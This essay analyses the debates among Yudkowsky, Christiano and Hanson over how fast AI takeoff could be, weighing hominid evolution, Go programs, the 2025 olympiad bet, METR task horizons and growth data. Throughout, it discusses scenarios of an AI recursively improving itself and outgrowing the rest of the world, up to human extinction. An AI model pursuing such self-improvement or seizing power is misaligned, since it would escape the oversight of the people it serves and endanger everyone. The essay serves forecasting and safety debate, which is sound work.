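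They were measuring different things. Christiano defines slow takeoff by world output, which measures impact, and by that kind of measure there was little warning of the impact hominids would later have. His position therefore depends on investors reacting to early signs in a way natural selection could not.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky questioned whether investors would fund the research that leads to general intelligence. They might neglect it and spend heavily on better factory robots instead. He imagined an owner of cheetahs who wants speed and can copy rival species and invest in whatever looks promising. The owner copies falcons rather than humans, because humans were slower than cheetahs until they built fast machines, very late in their history.

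Christiano said the story left out the use of AI that mattered most to him, which was replacing the people who design robots. He was asking when AI could do that, and evolution had "no analog" for it. Early humans could not improve how natural selection worked, but an AI company can use a mediocre system to speed up its research. He expected companies to start doing this years before any takeover. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could replace human designers, the world "is about to end or has already ended".

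Christiano is right that the hominid record contains no evidence about using AI to help with research. This gap does not clearly favour his view, because AI that helps with research gives early warning and earns money but also makes recursive self-improvement possible.

A reader commented that people had in fact spent fortunes on a better cheetah by breeding faster horses. The fastest breeds now run at about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's 60, but cars and aeroplanes still overtook them. A forecast of transport based on progress in horse breeding would have been badly wrong. Christiano agreed that a new method often overtakes an old one, but thought people could usually watch both improve and estimate when that would happen.

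Christiano granted that human evolution was more like Yudkowsky's model of AI than his own in "how much did the winner take all". He did not think this was much evidence about companies, because companies can pool money and staff, and large coalitions should beat small ones, while species cannot form coalitions. Yudkowsky countered that small software teams had often beaten big companies between 1980 and 2000, and blamed later regulation for making this rarer. Christiano preferred to settle that point through predictions.

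### Is smooth progress the default?

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the 2018 essay was that it assumed smooth progress when it needed to argue for it. He called it "one very long filibuster" in favour of smoothness. In his view, it showed how each argument for a jump might fail, then returned to smooth progress as if that needed no defence. He asked what people would make of an essay that treated fast takeoff as the default in the same way. He suspected that Christiano had in mind mature manufacturing industries, where small improvements by many competitors add up each year.

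The complaint fairly describes the essay's structure, but Christiano did have a reference class, which he named in the 2021 dialogues. He expected AI to resemble early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels, genome sequencing "or basically anything else", and he thought Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons. They then argued over particular cases.

The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered. He thought so few people had been trying because the first aircraft would have little value. As aircraft improved, more people worked on them and progress became more like that of an industry. This is a good answer to a question about world output, but it is less reassuring if the first AI that works can then do most of the improving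 itself.

Nuclear fission is Yudkowsky's strongest case, since the first atomic pile had no weaker predecessor that produced useful power. Christiano called nuclear weapons "the outer limit of what looks plausible" for AI. He said even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and it took more years and money to make bombs a significantly cheaper means of destruction. He first linked the bomb to America's overwhelming share of military spending, then corrected himself. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the project took only a couple of percent of the American total. The correction helps Yudkowsky because it means a small part of a large budget produced the breakthrough.

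Yudkowsky also pointed out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Christiano's only direct reply was that Bitcoin was "small even compared to current AI". A better objection is that these cases are evidence about market concentration more than about sudden jumps in ability. People use a currency partly because others do, and big retailers have lower costs, so a small lead in quality can become a huge lead in size.

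AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example closer to AI. It did far better than specialists in the field expected, even though the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. Yudkowsky credited DeepMind's unusual skill at combining many existing ideas in one system, though he also said that neither version had affected the wider world much. Christiano admitted that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was small. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than the money spent on it, but a tenfold return in a case chosen for its success would not surprise him. Neither man estimated the program's value, so the case shows that a scientific jump can happen, but not that an economic one can.

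Yudkowsky and Christiano spent the most time on Go. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five or six years ahead of trend. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a system from 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress in about five, a lead of eleven years. After allowing for extra hardware and a testing method that made AlphaZero look stronger, he settled on about ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

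By AI Impacts' standard, jumps become rare at around ten years. Christiano attributed the jump in Go to low investment before a large laboratory replaced small teams and lone programmers. Yudkowsky worried that people could always find a measure afterwards that made a surprise look predictable, but the trend Christiano used came from a graph made in 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky had not foreseen AlphaGo's win over the champion Lee Sedol either. Expert forecasters had given it a 20% chance, and he had not disagreed.

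### Does money find the right path in time?

Christiano and colleagues agreed to summarize the dispute as whether AI would behave more like an innovation or an industry. Christiano accepted that innovations can be abrupt, but he thought they start small and become more predictable as they attract money and people. He claimed that the smooth cases were not handpicked, because people had looked at all the examples they could find. AI Impacts' later tally of large jumps qualifies that claim, though most of those jumps did not transform the economy.

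Yudkowsky doubted that investors would find the right approach in time. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something knowable that few people know. He argued that the 2018 essay describes a world with no such secrets about how to build powerful AI, where nobody could spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before somebody else had spent a hundred million. He compared it to an imaginary world in which companies had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19 because the profits were predictable. He also noted that even financial markets, with far more participants than the AI industry, react late and in sudden swings.

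Christiano agreed in November that his view required the research leading to transformative AI to be mainstream, and called this "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected that research to attract far more work than language models did in 2021.

One reader saw a problem with using the size of a field to predict jumps. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes in the Wright brothers' day, but more were working on balloons and airships, so the size of the field depends on whether those count. People can always explain a jump afterwards by defining the field narrowly enough. Christiano answered that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, and that in important fields people notice them and invest in them before they take the lead. This makes his rule usable, but only when people can identify the relevant field and its rivals in advance.

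The two men had just tested the rule on a recent result. On 3 November, Yudkowsky said that a new program called EfficientZero, if the claims about it were true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, or 2,000 times as many, but had reached a higher standard. The writer Gwern estimated that an efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano guessed that progress in the two previous years had been fourfold and twofold, so he considered another fourfold gain unremarkable.

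DeepMind, which seemed not to have cared much about this measure before, soon published similar results. Yudkowsky accepted that if the gain was fourfold over two years, it did not challenge Christiano's view at all. He told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning the outcome had favoured Christiano's predictions. He also argued that people should judge such predictions over many cases, because if progress is occasionally abrupt, Christiano will be right in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win back more every year or two. That is reasonable, but it means a few uneventful results can't refute him.

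### Growth on trend until a sudden end

Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, rather than leap to thousands of percent a year as in Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff. Christiano pointed out that actual growth was nearer 3–4%.

He had two main reasons to expect this. World output is the sum of a huge number of activities, so a large improvement in one of them soon meets a bottleneck in another. Governments also stop people from using many improvements. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but selling it took years of approvals. A car that drives itself in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads. It would be valuable in a new city built around such cars, but nobody would allow that city to be built, whereas an AI that could build its own advanced machines would not need anyone's permission.

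Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries, because explosive growth would not begin in slow, heavily regulated ones like housing and health care. Christiano expected it to begin with factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and data centres, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries all make the same regulatory mistakes. Cotra added that companies could change research, manufacturing and logistics without selling a new product to the public. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, an AI that writes code.

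Yudkowsky thought the gains from sharing work among chips would soon run out, but he took Codex more seriously. He guessed that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, but said he could well be wrong. He also said that a great improvement by AI to the whole process of making chips would matter more to a foom than he usually assumed. In his example, computer production starts at 2.5% of world output and quadruples. World output rises by less than a tenth, while the computing power available for AI grows enormously.

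This example suggests that world output is a poor way to settle the argument. It might not reflect a change that both men consider important, and it would look the same shortly before the sudden end Yudkowsky predicts as in a world where AI never takes off. His forecast also depends on a view of government that has little to do with hominids. A person could accept his existence argument and still expect factories to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky did agree that if AI clearly raised world growth to 10% in a year, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

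### How long would the slower version last?

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano might not disagree much about speed itself. Yudkowsky had said that going from below human ability to far above it could take two hours or a couple of years. Christiano thought two years was likely but two hours was impossible, because an AI that could foom in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours.

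Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the gap. Christiano proposed measuring an AI by how long it would take to improve itself to overwhelming power without human help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would appear about thirteen years before one that needs two hours, and would have finished long before the faster one existed.

The calculation fails if many systems would never foom, however long they ran. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, would foom even if it ran for a billion times as long, and Christiano agreed that it would just keep producing web pages. Both accepted that there is some threshold a system must cross before it can foom. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects the time needed to foom to fall from infinity to something short, while Christiano expects it to fall to something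 long and then shrink. Christiano said this was "probably the main important disagreement".

He expected AI to take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, just as culture overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast. AI output might double once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. If the intervals kept halving, everything after the handover would fit into one year. Yudkowsky asked when hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Nobody gave a date, and without one we can't tell from the hominid record whether the time to foom would start out long or short.

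### The concessions

These are the main points each man granted, with the section numbers from the transcripts:

| Who | What he granted | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | If developers aim for generality, its curve should look "at least somewhat different" from the one evolution produced | 5.5 |
| Yudkowsky | It is "very plausibly true" that AI will become general while simpler than a chimpanzee's brain | 5.5 |
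| Yudkowsky | The path to powerful AI might lie "squarely in the central direction of the gold rush" | 6.1 |
| Yudkowsky | A major innovation between chimpanzees and humans is "not mandated by the model the same way" as earlier ones | 9.5 |
| Yudkowsky | "You win a Bayes point", on EfficientZero | 18 |
| Christiano | A hard takeoff is "very likely" if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing | 5.6 |
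| Christiano | AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead of trend | 9.1 |
| Christiano | If AI that improves AI developed as AlphaZero did, "it would happen extremely fast" | 9.2 |
| Christiano | The idea that intelligence comes mainly from scale takes "a modest predictive hit" from big animals that are not very clever | 9.5 |
| Christiano | His view needs transformative AI to come from mainstream research | 17.1 |
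| Christiano | The winner took all in human evolution to a degree "more like your model" | 17.3 |

In saying "at least somewhat different", Yudkowsky conceded that there was a difference in the direction Christiano argued, but not that it was as large as Christiano claimed. He accepted that AI systems were already more general in some shallow ways than animals at a similar stage, but denied that anyone could infer from this that an economically transformative version must come first.

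Christiano also quantified his doubts in the comments on the third transcript. He gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, which agrees with the one-in-three figure in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. In the closing question thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he also said he had a broad distribution over possible futures.

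In the same comment, Christiano had written that his threshold for a fast takeoff was roughly meant to exceed any plausible historical precedent. A reader pointed him to early doublings of world output that AI Impacts had found around the time of the agricultural revolution. "Yeah, I think this was wrong," Christiano replied. He still suspected that better data would make those accelerations look less sharp, but he now described a fast takeoff as probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

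## How have forecasts drawn from the analogies fared?

Most of the dramatic forecasts in this dispute are about takeoff itself, so nobody can check them yet. Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month describes an economy that has already changed modes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting foom, which would also happen during takeoff, to take weeks or hours. By 2021 he firmly predicted foom only for systems well above the level of John von Neumann, and said he was less sure the further a system fell below that. Today's AI systems have not foomed, but this is therefore no evidence against him.

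Some of the other forecasts are about the years before takeoff. Several of these had little to do with either analogy, and the person who made them simply held both views:

| Forecast | Who made it | When events can test it | Did it follow from the analogy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy doubles every week to month | Hanson | During takeoff | Yes, from growth modes |
| Many owners share the gains | Hanson | Mostly during takeoff | Yes, from growth modes |
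| Brain emulation comes before hand-coded AI | Hanson | Before takeoff | No |
| One AI outgrows the rest of the world in weeks or hours | Yudkowsky | During takeoff | Partly, since it also depends on self-improvement |
| A fairly simple design can master many subjects | Yudkowsky | Partly before takeoff | Yes, from hominids |
| Economic growth stays near normal until a sudden end | Yudkowsky | Partly before takeoff | No, it came from his views on bottlenecks and regulation |
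| Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | During takeoff | No, it came from his argument about weaker versions |
| The odds of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Before takeoff | No |

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It used one neural network instead of the earlier AlphaGo's two, and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument.

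Hanson had argued that a mind's accumulated content matters more than its basic design. But when DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go to build AlphaGo Zero, the program got stronger. Hanson had also expected AI developers to depend on components from many specialised firms, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero needed few such components. Yudkowsky added that in about two years Go programs had gone from being no match for professionals to being far better than them, without rewriting their own design.

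He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own views. But a result he did not expect can count against Hanson's theory without doing much to confirm his own, because the hominid analogy is about a small change that makes a mind general, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

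Hanson replied that the issue was still whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Programmers had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He also cited his estimate that, at past rates of progress averaged over all fields, human-level AI might take centuries.

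A reader complained that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence, even though DeepMind had improved the program by removing complexity. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. In *How Different AGI Software*, written after earlier progress in Go, he had granted that a small, secretive team sometimes makes an innovation that greatly improves one product, but repeated that such gains are rare.

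According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his mind if he saw examples of large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. So he would accept the hominid case as evidence if someone showed that the human brain has a better design than other primate brains.

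Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed world with simple rules. He suggested that Hanson's supporters might fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that humans took centuries to learn and an AI could not absorb quickly. He asked them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computing power beat more specialised programs. These models took in a large share of written human knowledge in a single training process, so Hanson's expectation that developers would have to assemble ability subject by subject has not held up well. His belief in the importance of content has held up better, because language models depend heavily on human writing, although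 AlphaGo Zero managed without human games.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was claiming that events had turned out much further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had not expected such simple architectures to produce systems that generalise, or those systems to improve so quickly with more computing power. He thought his main mistake in 2008 was letting himself be influenced too much by an audience that took Hanson seriously.

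Yudkowsky had a good case on architecture, but he and Hanson had disagreed about more than that. He also said that using ten thousand specialised chips on a problem was not a familiar way to make progress when they first argued. If ability depends on that much hardware, the leading projects need a great deal of money, which makes a small team in a basement less likely to win. Yudkowsky also moved slightly towards Christiano's view, reasoning that if scaling alone could take AI somewhat past human ability, it was more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

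### Brain emulation

In 2008, Hanson expected that brain emulations would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. That looks wrong, since nobody has emulated a human brain, while trained neural networks already write software and prove theorems. His forecast was about which would first match a human worker across the full range of tasks, so he could still be right about the order, but AI is now well ahead.

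Engineers build today's systems by writing a fairly short program, and training then sets the billions of numbers that determine most of what the system can do. These systems are therefore not hand-coded in the 2008 sense either. Neither man had centred his forecast on this kind of AI.

The growth-mode analogy would work just as well with any cheap substitute for human labour, so it didn't imply that emulation would come first. Hanson based that forecast on a separate judgement about how hard it would be to write a mind's software by hand. The forecast's failure doesn't affect his doubling times, but it weakens his reasons for putting the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI below 1%, because he had expected emulations to transform the world first.

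Developing AI through language models rather than emulations also affects how much warning people get. As Hanson had said, an emulation would go straight from useless to about as good as a person. Language models became commercially useful while they were still much worse than people at most jobs. Christiano had expected weaker versions to be useful in this way, and it has given rivals and investors years to react. The remaining steps may be less gradual.

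### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something they disagreed about that would be settled before takeoff. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, set over two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms:

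- **The event:** an AI built before the contest wins a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of a proposed test called the IMO Grand Challenge.
- **The odds:** Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.
- **A harder version:** Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

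Yudkowsky had worded his own forecast slightly differently, to cover whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their code before the contest, and he did not want to lose because one had failed to do so.

The stake was credibility, measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happens. Christiano treated the odds as exactly 8% and 16%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

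log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and no gold medal would earn Christiano

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano's figure was close to the general view, since forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance at about 8%.

Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024 with 28 points out of 42, though its system took longer than the contest allows. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both companies' models solved the first five problems but not the sixth. OpenAI said its model was a general-purpose language model that worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

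Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad certified Google's result, but that OpenAI had not entered and instead evaluated its own model. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof and required them to agree. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores like these depend heavily on conditions such as how much computing time a system gets and whether someone picks the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance.

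### How the bet came out

Before the result, Christiano explained how he would judge it in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but would give no partial credit. The developer also had to choose its system before seeing the problems. A later commenter on the bet page reported that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it.

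He lost on the medal, but his more specific forecast held, because neither system solved the hardest problem. In his comment on the market, he said he had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would get gold in a year with a low threshold. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the branch of mathematics the sixth problem came from. But he said public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not blame the error entirely on misjudging the problems.

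Christiano had also said in 2022 what a gold medal would do to his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the second change means that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. Combined with his overall figure of 8%, this gives

P(gold | hard takeoff) = 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 13%

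P(gold | no hard takeoff) = 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 6%

He reasoned that a win would suggest AI progress was limited more by how hard people tried than by slow, steady improvement from scaling.

The same post explains why the bet tested so little of the wider dispute. Machine theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on it, so the bet couldn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The field also had little economic value, so the bet couldn't test whether investors find the important ideas in time. Christiano called it mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had not found a clean disagreement on the more important questions.

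The result is also weak evidence about Yudkowsky's reasons for his forecast. One participant thought most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted this made him uneasy about the bet. Someone could have given high odds out of optimism about neural networks, without any view about hominids or foom. Another commenter thought a win should increase Yudkowsky's credibility by about 5%, far less than the doubling that Christiano's bit implied. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

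Yudkowsky had a different complaint. In the comments, he stressed that he and Christiano had chosen the olympiad only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Neither forecast would have been resolved by 2025.

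### Was the gold medal a jump?

The medal surprised most forecasters. In July 2021, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043. It moved to 2029 a year later and to 2026 by July 2024. The biggest revision came between July 2021 and July 2022, long before any AI won a medal, and Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their odds during that year.

The mathematics itself was less of a surprise. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that some results could produce hype without telling anyone much that was new. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued afterwards that this had happened. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

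| Problem | Chen's rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved |

Most olympiads have two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was exceptionally hard. Google's specialised system had already solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and one of its language models had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. The new models solved five problems, all easier than either of those. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, because each model had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in any of the five proofs. This judgement applies to mid-2025, and AI systems have since gone well beyond school-level problems.

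A gold medal depends on a score threshold, so an AI can win one by getting only slightly better. Other measures made the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) look ordinary. Alexander Wei of OpenAI compared tests by how long strong human competitors need for each problem. That time rose from about 0.1 minutes on an early set of school arithmetic questions to 1 minute and 10 minutes on later tests, and then to about 100 minutes at the olympiad. A mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* thought that AI systems had begun solving problems that take people about an hour and a half right on schedule, judging by a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

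METR's chart shows the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. The length doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. At the faster rate, a 20% cut equals only about a month of progress.

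A curve that gets steeper without a visible break fits Christiano's picture better than a leap by a single system would have. But Yudkowsky's side can accept the same curve, because a chain reaction also builds up continuously before it sustains itself. The chart also might not show a jump in ability at the top of its range. In May 2026 METR said that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and one of the models it had tested had already reached at least that level.

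The task horizon measures software and similar work that METR can set as a test, not economic growth, so the steeper curve doesn't confirm Hanson's next growth mode either. Economists who expect long lags would point out that a company may still need years to reorganise around a system that can do such work.

### How far ahead was the leader?

The olympiad also provides a small test, which the bet was not designed for, of what both analogies suggest about how concentrated AI capability will be among developers. Two large laboratories solved the same five problems in the same year, using approaches that one of OpenAI's researchers called a bit different. Harmonic, a much smaller company, solved the same five with a system that writes proofs a computer can check. DeepMind had seemed far ahead of everyone else at Go in 2017, and Yudkowsky had used this to argue against Hanson, but no developer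 had a similar lead in olympiad mathematics in 2025.

Publicly available models were not far behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved the third problem when testers took the best of four attempts, and earned substantial partial credit on two others. A UCLA professor claimed that the same model reached gold-medal level with better prompting and checking, but nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI reported it.

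This is what Hanson would expect if ideas leak and many teams can reach the same innovation. But the companies also had AI abilities that they had not released to customers. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for many months, and Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the result had surprised even many of his colleagues. A lead of several months matters little when the economy doubles every couple of decades, but it could matter a great deal if AI were improving many times faster.

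The close race is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because he predicted a single winner mainly for the period after an AI can do most of the work of improving itself. The evidence so far counts against one laboratory being far ahead throughout the approach to takeoff, but neither of his analogies strictly required such a lead.

### Economic growth

The economic record is even less decisive. World output has grown by nowhere near 10% in any year since the 2021 dialogues. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast, but neither Christiano's nor Hanson's required faster growth by now.

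In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet that would have tested his disagreement with Yudkowsky more directly. He gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045 and that he and Yudkowsky would both attribute the growth to automation. Four years at 10% raises output by about 46%, so this condition is easier to meet than the four-year doubling in his definition of slow takeoff.

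The bet was awkward to settle. Yudkowsky would win before 2045 only if the world looked likely to end before four years of growth could happen. One example would be output growing by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found it unsatisfying that the payout might come just before the world ended.

If he had spread his 25% evenly from early 2022 to 2045, only about five percentage points would have fallen before October 2026, so normal growth over that period should barely change anyone's view of him. Normal growth would be stronger evidence against his picture if it continued after AI came to do most kinds of intellectual work.
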